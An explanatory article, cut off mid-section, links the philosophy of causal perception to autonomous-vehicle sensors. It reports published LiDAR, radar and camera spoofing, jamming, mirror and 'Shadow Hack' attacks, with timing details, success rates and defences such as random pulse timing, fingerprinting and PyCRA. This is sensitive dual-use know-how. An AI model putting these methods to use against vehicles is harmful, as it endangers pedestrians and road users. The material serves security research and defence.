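# How AI Perception Is Tied to the World Through Its Sensors, and How Spoofing and Failure Break the Tie

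## What it means for a report to be caused by the world

Machine perception is the part of an AI system that turns measurements into claims about the surroundings. Self-driving cars, drones, warehouse robots and chatbots that accept photographs all depend on it. A sensor takes in light, sound or radio waves and produces data, called a reading. A model interprets the reading, and the system then states or acts on a claim about the scene, called a report, such as a person ahead, a free parking space or a position on a map. A report is evidence about the scene only if the scene helped to produce it. Faults, false signals and a model's guesswork can all lead to the same report even when the scene played no part in producing it.

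### From a child in the road to a report

On January 23, 2026, a Waymo taxi with no safety driver hit a child who had run out from behind a tall SUV near an elementary school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026), Waymo said the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and federal regulators opened an investigation. In a statement printed in CarComplaints' *Waymo Driverless Vehicle Hits Child in California*, Waymo also said the car detected the person as soon as they began to emerge. If the company is right, the child caused the car's software to produce a report along the lines of "pedestrian ahead".

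In a vehicle of this kind, the child causes the report roughly as follows. Daylight bounces off the child's clothes into a camera. Laser pulses from the car's LiDAR, which measures distance by timing their return, also bounce off the child, as do radio waves from the radar. The camera's reading is a grid of pixel values, the LiDAR's is a set of three-dimensional points (a point cloud), and the radar's is a set of distances and speeds. Software combines these readings into one estimate of what is where (sensor fusion), and a trained model labels part of that estimate a pedestrian. Some designs instead run a model on each reading first and then fuse the labels. Either way, the label goes to the planning software, which triggers braking. *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that planning and control cannot work reliably without this perception stage.

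An error can enter anywhere along the path, and its effect is hard to predict from the error alone. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo et al., 2025) reviewed 121 papers on sensor attacks against cars, ground robots and drones, and traced how false data move from module to module. Many errors disappear because sensor fusion overrides them or because they last for a single frame, but others grow. Attackers have trouble planting a false car within five metres of a modern LiDAR, but a false car at middle distance that moves convincingly from frame to frame can make the real car brake hard, because the prediction software extends the false car's path and predicts a collision.

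How exposed a sensor is to spoofing depends mainly on where the energy it measures comes from. A passive sensor, such as a camera, a thermometer or a satellite-navigation receiver, only takes in energy that is already there. An active sensor, such as LiDAR, radar or an ultrasonic parking sensor, sends out energy and measures what comes back. Shoukry, Martin and colleagues (2016), in *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors*, call passive sensors naïve listening devices, because they pass on whatever arrives and cannot check where it came from. The designers of an active sensor at least control the signal it sends out.

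Attackers can spoof a sensor, making it deliver a false but plausible reading, such as laser returns from a pedestrian who does not exist. They can jam it, drowning out its signal or blinding it so that it delivers nothing useful. They can also use an adversarial input, which is a scene or reading designed to make the model misinterpret it, such as a printed patch on a road sign. The camera may photograph the patch accurately, in which case the error arises in the model.

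### True reports that owe nothing to the scene

A report can be true without being caused by what it describes, so checking whether it is true is not enough. Suppose a spoofer suppresses a LiDAR's real returns and injects the outline of a pedestrian at a spot where a pedestrian happens to be standing. The report is true, but it would have been the same if the road had been empty.

Philosophers have worked on this problem for human eyes. Grice (1961), in *The Causal Theory of Perception*, imagined a man to whom it looks as if there is a clock on the shelf. There is in fact a clock on the shelf. But an expert is stimulating the man's cortex to produce the impression, and when somebody moves the clock or takes it away, the impression stays as it was. Grice thought we should be inclined to say that the man does not see the clock, because it played no part in how things looked to him. His other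 case needs no brain surgery. It looks to someone as if a pillar stands at a certain distance, and a pillar does stand there, but a mirror hides it and reflects a different pillar that looks just like it. The viewer sees the reflected pillar and not the hidden one. (A mirror can play a similar trick on a LiDAR.)

Ordinary speakers only partly agree. *Folk Intuitions about the Causal Theory of Perception* analysed 68 sets of answers to cases of this sort from people with no training in philosophy. On a scale from 1 to 10, agreement that you "see" the hidden pillar averaged 2.1. For the clock it averaged 4.4, but opinion was split, with a quarter of the participants choosing 1 and 15 percent choosing 10. Perhaps the everyday word "see" requires only that nothing blocks the view. That would count against the view that causation is part of what the word means. It matters much less to somebody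 deciding whether to trust a car, because a report like the one in the clock case would have been the same with nothing there, whether or not we call it seeing.

Grice thought a causal link was necessary for seeing an object, but he also noticed that it is not sufficient. When someone looks at a clock in daylight, the sun and their own eyes both help cause the visual impression, but they don't see their eyes. Requiring that a change in the cause affect only part of the view would exclude such background causes, but Grice gave a counterexample in which several objects on a dark night are each lit by their own hidden torch. Changing one torch changes only part of the view, yet the viewer sees the object and not the torch. Grice ended by using ordinary cases, such as looking at one's hand in good light, to indicate the right kind of link, and left its details to specialists.

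Lewis (1980), in *Veridical Hallucination and Prosthetic Vision*, tried to specify the kind of causal link that seeing requires. One of his cases is a blind man with electrodes in his brain and a light meter on his head. Whenever the scene in front of him is bright enough, the meter switches on the electrodes, which always give him a visual experience of the same landscape. If that landscape happens to be in front of him, the scene causes his experience and matches it, yet he does not see.

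Lewis argued that the light meter does not provide sight because the experience does not vary enough with the landscape. A different landscape of the same brightness would have produced the same experience, so the match was luck. He did not think the abnormal causal route was the problem. Someone with a good prosthetic eye, made of a miniature television camera, a computer and electrodes in the brain, would see even though most of the usual route through lens, retina and nerve is missing. A car's perception system is roughly a prosthetic eye that is not connected to a person.

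Lewis proposes taking a large class of scenes that might have been before the eyes and dividing it into many groups that do not overlap. The subject sees if every scene in the class would cause an experience that closely matches it, and scenes from different groups would cause different experiences. Matching alone is not enough, because an experience of total darkness matches every pitch-dark scene equally well and distinguishes none of them. The condition can be met to different degrees, depending on how large the class is, how many groups it has and how close the match is. A subject can also see even if some possible scenes would cause experiences that don't match them. Lewis imagined a man under hypnosis to whom every Martian looks like a black cat, but who sees perfectly well when there are no Martians about. Likewise, a pedestrian detector that fails in fog may work properly on a clear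 day.

Lewis supplied the hardest case for this view. A man's eyes are working normally, but a censor stands by, ready to give him exactly the experience he is now having if the scene were any different. The scene happens to match the experience, so the censor does nothing. Since any other scene would have produced the same experience, Lewis concluded that the man does not see. Le Catt (1982), in *Censored Vision*, replied that he plainly does, and proposed looking at the steps between the scene and the experience. If the scene had been different, the signal partway along the nerve would have been different. If only that signal had been different, with the censor still idle, the experience would have been different. Each step depends on the one before it, even though the experience does not depend on the scene. Lewis wrote this reply himself under his cat's name, as Aeon's *Forging Philosophy*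 (2023) recounts.

Most philosophers seem to agree with Le Catt about the word "see", but for machines, Lewis's original verdict looks like the better one to build on. Suppose a car has a fallback routine that issues "pedestrian ahead" whenever the detector finds nothing. When the detector does find a pedestrian, every link from pedestrian to report works properly, but the report is still no evidence of a pedestrian, because the car would have issued it on an empty road. Le Catt's analysis also reveals a practical risk, which is that engineers can test every link separately, find that each one works, and still have a system whose reports do not vary with the scene.

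*Perception as Controlled Hallucination* challenges Lewis with the opposite kind of case, in which experience varies with an object but has no contact with it. A man wears a brain stimulator that makes him seem to see a clock. A detector in the shelf switches the stimulator off if the clock is missing, and sends nothing if the clock is there. His experience depends on the clock, but no energy passes from the clock to his experience, and the paper concludes that he does not see it. That may well be right about seeing, but as an instrument the arrangement is a fair guide to the clock while it works. Its weakness is that a dead detector also sends nothing, so the man would still seem to see a clock whether or not one was there.

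### The working criterion

A criterion for machines can keep Lewis's requirement that perception vary with the scene, and add that the variation must pass through the sensor. Let F be a feature of the scene, Y the sensor's reading and R the report. The report is grounded in F if changing F alone would change R by way of Y.

The word "alone" is needed because of another of Lewis's cases, in which a computer predicts a man's hallucinations a few seconds ahead and lights up a screen in front of him to match. The screen and his experience always agree, but only because his earlier brain states cause both. Changing the screen by hand would not change his experience. Test videos can create the same problem. If every clip of a school gate has children in it, a model that recognises only the gate will seem to recognise children. "By way of Y" excludes other routes, such as a radio message from a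 crossing guard, which might make a report dependable even though it didn't come from the sensor. The report must also change in the right way. A thermometer that always reads two degrees too high varies with the temperature but never matches it, so Lewis's requirement of a match is needed as well as the requirement of variation.

Writing the path as two functions shows where it can break:

Y = s(F, N)

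R = m(Y, K)

Here N is everything else that affects the sensor, including noise and any attacker's signal, and K is everything the model brings with it, from training, from maps or from earlier moments. The test is to replace F with some alternative F′, hold N and K fixed, and see what happens to R. (With random noise, one compares how often each report appears.)

If R does not change as it should, it may depend only on K and not on Y. For example, a model might report pedestrians at every school gate at eight in the morning, or describe a photograph it was never given, which researchers call a mirage.

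Another is that Y does not change when F does, so that s(F, N) and s(F′, N) are the same reading. Spoofing, jamming and a camera frozen on an old frame all cause this. It also happens without a fault or an attacker. While the child in Santa Monica was still behind the SUV, the car's readings were presumably much the same as they would have been with no child there, so they would have given no basis for a report that nobody was behind the SUV.

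In the remaining case, Y follows F but the model misreads Y. For example, a camera accurately records a life-size photograph of a cyclist on the back of a van, and the model reports a cyclist. The report depends on the reading, but it follows the picture and would be the same whether or not a cyclist were on the road. Intervening at different points tells these failures apart. If substituting a very different reading does not change the report, the model is not using the reading. If changing the scene does not change the reading, the fault lies at or before the sensor. If the reading changes with the scene and the model responds to readings in general, but the report is still wrong, the model has misread the reading.

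"Grounding" has two other common meanings in AI. In computer vision, visual grounding means matching a phrase to a region of an image, usually by drawing a box around it. A model can do this perfectly for a pedestrian in a forged video, so a correct box doesn't show that the pedestrian was there. In philosophy and cognitive science, symbol grounding is about how a word or internal symbol gets its meaning. A thermostat's reading can be grounded in the temperature of the room without the thermostat understanding heat, and a person who knows what "pedestrian" means can still report one who is not there.

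### What no computation on a reading can settle

A better model can correct misreadings, and better training can make a model use its readings, but neither helps when the reading no longer depends on the scene. Suppose that an unattacked scene with a real pedestrian and an attacked scene with an empty road produce exactly the same reading, y. A program that receives only y must give the same output in both cases, however much computing power or training data it has. If the program involves chance, it gives each output with the same probability in both cases.

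Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities on new evidence, gives the same result:

odds of attack after y = odds of attack before y × P(y | attack) / P(y | honest)

If a genuine scene and an attack produce the reading y equally often, the likelihood ratio is 1 and y does not change the odds of an attack. A system that assumes the scene is genuine will still usually be right if attacks are rare, but that assumption rests on the rarity of attacks rather than on the reading.

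Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, worked out the idea for power grids, water networks and other systems that linear equations can describe. In the simplest version, the sensors deliver y = Cx, where x is the true state of the system and C describes how each sensor responds to it. The attacker picks a false displacement z and adds Cz to the measurements. The result is Cx + Cz = C(x + z), which is the same as the output of a system not under attack in the state x + z, so no check on that one set of measurements can detect the attack.

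Checking readings over time helps a good deal, because a monitor that contains the equations of motion can reject sequences that an uncompromised system would not produce. To stay hidden, an attacker must then confine the attack to what control theorists call the zero dynamics, the movements of a system that leave no trace in its measurements. That is much harder, though not always impossible.

The extra information must come from outside the single reading, for example from knowledge of physics or from other sensors. Shoukry and colleagues give the example of a GPS position that changes at a different rate from the distance the wheels have covered, which suggests that one of the two sensors is faulty or under attack. A digital signature can show that a particular satellite or camera produced the data. An active sensor can also vary its pulses in a secret, random pattern and check that the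 echoes vary with them.

A monitor can challenge a sensor by injecting a test signal, but how much the response proves depends on what attackers can physically do to the sensor. Pasqualetti and colleagues proved that test signals give a monitor no extra power against an attacker who knows the full state of the system at every moment and can add any signal to any measurement. Effects in a linear system add up, so the response to the test signal arrives intact with the forgery on top of it, and the attacker need not even know the test signal. Shoukry and colleagues built a defence out of test signals, but they assume an attacker who works from a distance with real equipment, has to mask the true signal as well as add a false one, and cannot react faster than the equipment physically allows. An attacker who only replays an old recording does even worse, because the recording lacks the new test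 signal.

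## How false signals change what LiDAR, radar and cameras record

To forge a LiDAR's reading from a distance, an attacker has to get light into the receiver at the right moment. The sensor converts the delay between each infrared pulse and its echo into a distance:

distance = speed of light × delay / 2

The formula halves the result because the light travels out and back. Light covers about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so each nanosecond of delay adds 15 centimetres to the measured distance. Suppose a false pulse arrives 100 nanoseconds after the true echo and the LiDAR records it instead. The error is then

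300,000,000 m/s × 0.0000001 s / 2 = 15 m

and a pedestrian's coat 20 metres away becomes a point in the air 35 metres away. The point stays on the same line of sight, because the LiDAR gets the direction from where it was aiming and only the distance from the echo. An attacker can slide points along the beams but cannot push them sideways.

Sliding points alone can add an object. If false echoes arrive with the same delays as echoes from the back of a parked car, the point cloud will contain that shape, and a detection model will usually label it as a car. Sliding points can also remove an object, because most spinning LiDARs keep only the strongest echo from each pulse by default. A stronger false echo replaces the true one, and if this happens to most of the points on a pedestrian, the remaining points no longer form a pedestrian's shape.

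### Adding and removing objects on an older LiDAR

Most of the early research used the Velodyne VLP-16, a spinning LiDAR from 2016 with 16 lasers. Its pulses follow a fixed schedule, so an attacker who detects some of them can predict the rest and time false echoes to match. Before 2023, researchers trying to create fake objects this way had managed about 200 false points. A convincing fake of a car close ahead takes about 2,000, spread over 15 degrees of the view, so the researchers had to exploit detection models that would identify a car from far fewer.

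Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) removed that limit in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*. With better optics and electronics, they placed more than 6,000 false points across more than 80 degrees and drew recognisable cars, people and lettering in the VLP-16's point cloud. Individual points were off by about 10 centimetres along the beam, and the whole shape shifted by about 35 centimetres from one scan to the next. These errors correspond to timing errors of roughly 0.7 and 2.3 nanoseconds. Several software defences relied on phantoms being sparse or crude, so they may miss a dense, detailed one.

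Removing a real object takes less precision. *You Can't See Me* (Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that exploits a filter for echoes from very close to the sensor. LiDARs and driving software discard these echoes because measurements at that range are unreliable and the car's own roof can reflect the beam. The VLP-16 discards anything within 40 centimetres, and the open-source driving software Baidu Apollo extends this to 90 centimetres by default. The attack places a false echo inside this zone. The LiDAR keeps the false echo because it is stronger than the echo from a real pedestrian, and the filter then deletes it because it is too close. Both steps work as designed, but the detection model receives no echo from the pedestrian.

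Cao and colleagues physically tested this only on the VLP-16. In one trial, a person walked in front of a stationary car while the spoofer stood eight metres from the LiDAR, and the number of points from the person dropped to zero for about 17 seconds. In another, a car drove at about 5 km/h towards a traffic cone. The attack's success rate was 92.7 percent for removing at least 90 percent of the cone's points and 83.6 percent for removing all of them. Imprecise aiming caused the misses.

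The attack weakened with distance and in daylight, and Cao and colleagues suggested that infrared in sunlight might be interfering. Sato and colleagues later put more than 6,500 false points onto a VLP-16 outdoors in daylight from ten metres, where the earlier equipment had managed fewer than 1,000. They suspect that the earlier laser beam spread out too much. If so, the attackers' optics had limited the attack, and sunlight offers little protection.

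Cao and colleagues also proposed two ways of detecting removal attacks. Fake shadow detection caught 91.2 percent of attacks and correctly passed 82.5 percent of normal data. Azimuth-based detection caught every attack and passed 99.98 percent of normal data. The difference in false alarms matters more than the difference in detection rates, because a LiDAR typically completes about ten scans a second. Wrongly flagging 17.5 percent of scans would raise an alarm nearly twice a second on an ordinary drive.

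### Random pulse timing and pulse fingerprinting

Many newer LiDARs have one of two features that make it harder for attackers to place false echoes. Manufacturers added these features mainly to keep nearby LiDARs from interfering with each other.

Random pulse timing varies the gap between pulses, so an attacker can no longer predict when a pulse will leave, and the false echo comes back at the wrong delay. If the pulse leaves 100 nanoseconds earlier than expected, the false point lands 15 metres too far away. These errors stretch the flat back of a phantom car into a long smear. Sato and colleagues measured the variation on five LiDARs. It scatters false points with a standard deviation of 1.5 metres on the Robosense Helios, and by up to 45 metres in either direction on the Livox Horizon.

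Pulse fingerprinting marks the pulse itself. The Hesai XT32 sends two pulses for each measurement and varies the gap between them, and it apparently accepts an echo only if the gap matches. (Hesai doesn't publish the details, so Sato and colleagues inferred this from the pulses they recorded.)

To attack sensors whose schedule they could not predict, the team fired pulses so rapidly that at least one would arrive whenever the LiDAR was listening. The false points then fall at random distances. That is useless for drawing a car but good enough for erasing one. The study covered nine LiDARs, seven of which appear in its main measurements:

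| LiDAR | Relevant feature | False points added | Real points removed by rapid pulses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velodyne VLP-16 | None | 6,523 | 5,358 |
| Velodyne VLP-32c | Fires two lasers at once | 9,711 | 8,778 |
| Robosense Helios | Random timing | 3,203 | 4,108 |
| Livox Horizon | Random timing | 19,182 | about 19,200 |
| Intel RealSense L515 | Random timing | 321 | about 206,000 |
| Ouster OS1-32 | Random timing | 28 | 28 |
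| Hesai XT32 | Fingerprinting | 113 | 113 |

The Ouster recorded only 28 false points, but the team lacked a laser of the right wavelength for it, so the low count isn't evidence of good protection. The RealSense gained few false points and lost a great many real ones, probably because its range is only nine metres and most of the random distances fell outside it. The team could draw a shape of their choosing on only one of the seven sensors, the VLP-16, so a high count of false points doesn't mean that the attacker controlled where they went. Although the VLP-32c is from the same older generation, it prevents such drawing because its lasers fire in pairs and both points of a pair land at the same distance.

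Random timing therefore stops precise forgeries but not the removal of real objects. In an outdoor test, rapid pulses hid five real cars from Apollo's detection model for more than ten seconds.

Sato and colleagues simulated attacks with the measured errors on five detection models trained on KITTI, a widely used collection of driving data. The phantom car attacks succeeded 80 to 100 percent of the time without random timing, and 16 to 34 percent of the time on average with it. How much random timing helped also depended heavily on the training data. Among versions of one model design, PointPillars, it cut the success rate to 10 percent for Apollo's version but left it at 100 percent for the version trained on another collection, nuScenes. The nuScenes version would report a car from as few as ten scattered points, so it still detected the phantom after random timing had smeared its points.

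More randomness did not always help either. With the KITTI version of PointPillars, the phantom succeeded 2 percent of the time under the Helios's slight variation and 60 percent under the much larger variation of another LiDAR, the Leddar Pixell. The study counted as a success any detected object that overlapped the intended spot, however slightly, so some of these successes may be stray "cars" that the model found in the scatter, though these are still false detections.

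Fingerprinting has a different weakness, which is that about 100 of the attacker's points pass the XT32's check by chance. A random hundred points from the outline of a car are usually enough for a model to report a car, and the simulated success rate of phantom cars fell by only 3 percent on average. Fingerprinting works better against attacks that remove a real car, because losing a hundred points leaves most of the car's points in place. The success rate of removal was 63 percent lower on average than with the VLP-16, and removal never caused a collision in simulated driving.

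A more complicated fingerprint would let fewer false points through, but it needs more pulses, and eye-safety rules cap the total power. If each measurement uses N pulses, each pulse gets 1/N of the power and the range shrinks to roughly 1/√N of its single-pulse value, so using four pulses would roughly halve it. Random timing does not reduce the range this way, which is why Sato and colleagues recommend it for all future LiDARs. They could not test Waymo's in-house LiDARs, which are not on sale, or models that use a wavelength of 1,550 nanometres, so these figures do not establish how a Waymo would perform under attack.

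### Attacks on a car at 60 km/h

In all the tests so far, the LiDAR was either standing still or moving at walking pace, and never more than about ten metres from the spoofer. They did not show whether anyone could keep a laser on a sensor the size of a coffee tin as it came down a road. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025), Sato, Suzuki and colleagues tested this on a private road. They mounted a LiDAR on a car and drove it at up to 60 km/h towards a pedestrian standing two metres to the side of the lane, while roadside equipment tracked the LiDAR from as far as 110 metres away.

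When a laser attacked the Livox Horizon, a LiDAR with random timing, at 60 km/h, the detector missed the pedestrian every time between 70 and 30 metres and 96 percent of the time between 30 and 20 metres. A car at that speed needs about 20 metres to brake, not counting reaction time. Driving faster did not weaken the attack. Without the attack, the detector still missed the pedestrian 24 percent of the time at 60 to 70 metres, so some of the misses at that range would have happened anyway. But it never missed the pedestrian between 40 and 10 metres without the attack, so the attack caused all the misses there.

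The same researchers also found a way past fingerprinting. They reasoned that the check must allow some tolerance, because no sensor can measure the gap between two pulses exactly. If attack pulses arrive at regular intervals, the chance that one falls within the tolerance is

chance of passing = tolerance / interval between attack pulses

up to a maximum of 1. Pulses five times further apart than the tolerance would pass 20 percent of the time, and pulses closer together than the tolerance would always pass. The obstacle is heat, since a laser that fires too rapidly overheats and becomes too weak to drown out the true echo. The team got round this by firing fast only during the small part of each scan in which the LiDAR was looking at the object they wanted to hide.

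In stationary tests on two fingerprinting LiDARs, the XT32 and the Hesai AT128, the earlier attack had removed at most about 20 percent of the points in a chosen area. The new one removed 96 and 100 percent. It hid a real car 12 metres from the XT32 for 15 seconds, with a success rate of 98 percent. The same group took about a year to defeat the XT32, which had come through the simulated driving tests without a collision. In road tests of the AT128 at 60 km/h, the attack hid the pedestrian every time until the car was 40 metres away, but only half the time at 20 metres, because the equipment sometimes failed to pick up the LiDAR's pulses.

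Fingerprinting still makes the attacker's job harder. The attack works only over a narrow part of the view, and on the XT32, widening that part from 20 to 60 degrees cut the share of points removed from 96 to 38 percent. Random timing has been a better defense against forged shapes. Sato and colleagues injected more than 1,000 false points into a LiDAR on a car moving at 60 km/h, but their method relies on predictable timing, so it threatens older models.

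### Mirrors and missing ground

A mirror gets round both random timing and fingerprinting, because the light it returns really did come from the LiDAR's own laser. A pulse that hits a mirror can bounce to some other object and come back the same way. The LiDAR has no means of telling that the path was bent, so it records

measured distance = distance to the mirror + distance from the mirror to the object

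in a straight line. With a mirror five metres away and a wall six metres from the mirror, the wall appears eleven metres away, behind the glass. This is Grice's hidden pillar with a laser in place of the viewer's eye. The phantom is also stable, since the mirror image of a fixed wall stays in one place while the car moves, although the visible part of it changes. If the mirror instead throws the pulse at the sky, no echo returns, and whatever stands behind the mirror disappears.

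In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) used mirrors to hide and add objects in the point cloud of an Ouster OS1-128 LiDAR on the roof of a car. When they put a mirror in front of a traffic cone four metres ahead, the cone vanished from the point cloud at every angle they tested. The driving software Autoware mapped the spot as free space, although the cone and mirror were both there. To add an object, they placed mirrors at the corner of a turn and drove towards them at 8 km/h. Autoware reported an unknown object with two mirror tiles, a car at 65 percent confidence with four, and a car at 74 percent confidence with six.

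These results are preliminary. They come from one type of LiDAR in a car park at very low speed, and the car was stationary in the first cone trials. A faster car would spend less time in the region where the reflection lines up. But the principle is hard to dispute, and ordinary shop windows and wet roads produce the same kind of false point without an attacker.

A thermal camera may help. In the tests by Yahia and colleagues, the mirror that hid the cone showed up as a cool rectangle against warm asphalt, and the phantom car had no heat signature. On a hot day the contrast can disappear, and rain or dirt can cover the lens. A missing heat signature is also weak evidence that no car is there, because a real car parked all night may be no warmer than the road.

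Laying the mirror flat on the road deflects the pulses that would have hit the asphalt, which leaves a patch with no points. Such gaps normally occur behind solid objects, which block the beam. Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues showed in *Invisible but Detected* that some detection models detect a car when the data contains a gap of the right shape, even if no car is there. They call the attack Shadow Hack.

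The cause seems to lie in the training data. KITTI's labellers could see photographs as well as point clouds, and they marked cars with few or no LiDAR points. Of 28,242 labelled cars, 332 contain no points and about a tenth contain ten or fewer. A model trained on these labels can learn to report a car from its shadow, the gap it leaves in the point cloud. In a test with a mirror sheet on a real road and an Ouster OS1-64 LiDAR, PointPillars reported a car in every scan at 10 metres and in 98 percent at 15 metres, but in none at 5, 20 or 25 metres. SECOND-IoU reported one almost every time at 10 metres and rarely or never at the other distances. PointRCNN classifies individual points and does not use the gaps between them, and the attack never worked on it in simulation.

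The LiDAR received no light from that patch of road and accurately recorded none, so in this report's terms the mirror sheet is an adversarial input rather than spoofing. The proposed defence therefore checks the model's output. It counts the points inside each detected car, excluding those near the ground, and rejects the detection if there are too few. With suitable thresholds, it rejected all the false cars in 111 attacked scans and barely changed the model's accuracy on ordinary KITTI data. It would presumably fail against the upright mirrors or a well-drawn laser phantom, because both put plenty of points inside the detected car.

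Shadow Hack also failed against versions of PointPillars trained on nuScenes and on another dataset, Lyft, whose labels leave out cars without LiDAR points. When Kobayashi and colleagues relabelled KITTI in a similar way, the attack became much less effective. Such labels are not a complete remedy, though, because the nuScenes and Lyft versions were the most easily fooled by injected points. In the laser tests they were also among the hardest to blind by removing points, while Apollo's and Waymo's training data produced the opposite pattern. A model that reports a car on little evidence is hard to blind but easy to fool with phantoms, and neither kind of training data removes this trade-off.

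### Electrical interference with a LiDAR

Radio signals can add false points to a LiDAR's data or remove real ones. The receiver turns a faint flash of light into a tiny current, amplifies it and records when the voltage crosses a threshold. The wires and circuit-board tracks that carry this current also act as small aerials, so a strong enough radio signal can induce a voltage in them. If that voltage crosses the threshold 200 nanoseconds after the laser fires, the timing circuit registers an echo from 30 metres away, although no light has arrived. Continuous interference can instead mask the real echoes with noise, so that points drop out.

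Metal shielding and electrical filtering protect a LiDAR against radio waves, but the coloured filters that keep most sunlight out of the receiver do not. The features already described also help to some extent. Random timing still scatters the false points, and a fingerprint check still rejects a voltage spike without a matching partner, provided that the interference enters before the check. Other circuits in a LiDAR have no such check. If interference disrupted the control of the spinning motor or scanning mirror, the distances could be correct but the directions wrong. If it disrupted a temperature monitor, the sensor might shut itself down.

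### Radar

Radar also measures distance by delay, but a typical car radar doesn't time individual pulses. It sends a chirp, a radio signal whose frequency rises steadily. By the time an echo returns, the outgoing signal has moved on to a higher frequency, and the gap between the two reveals the delay:

distance = speed of light × frequency gap / (2 × rate of rise)

If a radar chirp's frequency rises by 30 megahertz every microsecond, an object 50 metres away produces a gap of 10 megahertz between the transmitted and received signals. An attacker who sends back a copy of the chirp with an extra delay of 100 nanoseconds adds 3 megahertz to the gap, so the object appears 15 metres further away. The same delay would add the same distance on a LiDAR.

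A radar also measures speed, from the small changes between the echoes of successive chirps. A spoofer can fake both speed and distance, but must keep them consistent. For example, a phantom car that seems to approach at 10 metres per second must also come one metre closer every tenth of a second.

Jamming is easier because a radar's echo fades faster with distance than a jammer's signal. The radar's signal spreads out on the way to the object and again on the way back, so the strength of the echo from a small object falls with the fourth power of distance. A jammer's signal travels only one way, so its strength falls with the square of distance. At twice the distance, the echo is a sixteenth as strong and the jammer's signal is a quarter as strong. A modest transmitter can therefore raise the background noise above the echo of a pedestrian, who reflects radio waves weakly, while the echo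 of a lorry remains detectable.

Other cars' radars can do the same by accident. A chirp whose frequency rises at a different rate from the radar's own sweeps briefly across the receiver and adds noise, while one with nearly the same rate and timing can look like an object. Varying the chirps unpredictably turns most of these phantoms into noise, much as random timing does for LiDAR, but the noise can still drown out weak echoes. Varying the chirps also doesn't help with reflections. Metal crash barriers reflect radio waves like mirrors, so a car reflected in one appears on the far side of the barrier.

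### Cameras

An attacker can spoof a camera with light of the right brightness and colour. Because the camera is passive, the attacker doesn't have to match a pulse or a chirp. The light can reach the camera from a surface in the scene or shine straight into the lens.

A projector can put the image of a person or a road sign on a wall or on the road. Because it can only add light, how visible the image is depends on how bright the surface already is. If the projector adds 200 lux, the standard unit of illumination, to a road in 20,000 lux of daylight, the picture is 1 percent brighter than its surroundings and practically invisible. Under a street lamp giving 10 lux, the bright parts of the picture are 21 times as bright as the road around them. As with the photograph of a cyclist on a van, the camera records the scene accurately and the model misinterprets it. Light shone directly into the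 lens acts on the sensor itself. It can saturate the pixels, turning part of the image white, or scatter between the pieces of glass and leave bright spots where the scene has none.

Attackers can use pulsed light to exploit how cameras handle scenes with both very bright and very dark areas. No single exposure suits both a tunnel and the sunlit road beyond it, so many vehicle cameras take a long and a short exposure in quick succession and merge them, a technique called high dynamic range. To compare the two, the software divides the light collected in each by its exposure time. This works only if the scene's brightness is the same during both exposures.

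Suppose the long exposure lasts 10 milliseconds and the short one 0.1, and a surface has a steady brightness of 1. The camera collects 10 units of light in the long exposure and 0.1 in the short one, and both give a brightness estimate of 1. A flash that adds 10 units during the long exposure raises the total to 20 and the estimate to 2, but the same flash during the short exposure raises the total to 10.1 and the estimate to 101. The merged image may then contain false highlights, or lose detail where the software relies on the wrong exposure. If the flashes repeat quickly enough, a person sees only a steady glow. LED traffic lights also flicker this way, and a camera with a very short exposure can record a lit signal as dark, so manufacturers already have reason to deal with the problem.

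An attacker can also change a camera's image by putting a film over the lens. A small mark on the film is too close to be in focus, so it spreads into a faint blur across much of the picture. A film that is slightly thicker on one side acts as a weak prism and bends all the light the same way. If it bends the light by one degree, an object 30 metres away appears about half a metre to the side, and one 60 metres away about a metre. A shift of half a metre can make a cyclist beside the lane appear to be in it, or the reverse.

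The same film over a LiDAR's window would bend the beam, but the LiDAR would still place each point along the direction in which it fired, so the points would shift sideways. A false laser pulse cannot do this. The film would also weaken the signal more than it does for a camera, because the light passes through it twice. If the film lets through 70 percent each time, 49 percent of the echo survives. For a surface large enough to fill the beam, that cuts the detection range by 30 percent, from 100 metres to 70. Unlike a roadside laser, the film travels with the car and has the same effect in every scan, so the false readings are consistent over time.

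## Testing a sensor with signals an attacker cannot predict

One way to check whether someone is feeding an active sensor a false signal is to switch off its transmitter briefly. The echo should then vanish, so any signal that still arrives came from somewhere else. Shoukry and colleagues based a defence on this idea, PyCRA (physical challenge-response authentication), which they introduced in 2015 and extended in 2016.

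### Random silences

PyCRA multiplies the sensor's normal outgoing signal, A(t), by a random on-off switch, u(t):

B(t) = u(t) × A(t), where u(t) is 1 or 0

At a random moment, the switch goes to 0 and the sensor stops transmitting for a few milliseconds. The measured object only reflects signals, so the true echo disappears. If an attacker keeps transmitting, the reading stays above zero and sets off the alarm.

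Suppose the sensor divides its time into slots and is silent in each with probability one half. An attacker with no time to react must guess which slots are silent, and the chance of matching all of 20 slots is

(1/2)^20 = 1/1,048,576

or about one in a million. Attackers don't have to match every slot, since staying quiet never gives them away, but it also lets the true echo through. A real sensor can't afford to be silent half the time either, because it measures nothing during a silence. If it is silent in 5 percent of slots, an attacker who transmits constantly has a 36 percent chance of lasting 20 slots, and it takes about 270 slots to bring that down to one in a million.

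The scheme assumes that the attacker has no access to the sensor's hardware or software and cannot switch off the spoofing signal instantly, but it assumes nothing about the attacker's computing power. The random sequence never leaves the sensor, so there is no shared key to steal.

PyCRA also assumes that nobody has tampered with the measured object. For radar and ultrasonic sensors, where the object is often the whole surroundings, Shoukry and colleagues thought tampering would take too much time and effort and would expose the attacker. The mirrors that Yahia and colleagues set up at the corner of a turn make that claim harder to believe for LiDAR. The reflected light stops when the LiDAR's laser stops, so the phantom car the mirrors create would pass PyCRA's test.

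A further complication is that the sensor's own signal takes time to die away. In one example it took 35 milliseconds, while the attacker noticed the silence at once and was off the air in 2. A check for a reading of zero would be useless here, because the sensor's own fading signal hides the attacker's. PyCRA therefore uses a mathematical model of how the signal should fade, and subtracts the predicted reading ŷ from the actual reading y. The difference is the residual, and the alarm depends on its average square during the silence:

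g = average of (y − ŷ)²

In the example, g crossed the alarm threshold when the silence began, because the model had no explanation for the attacker's last 2 milliseconds.

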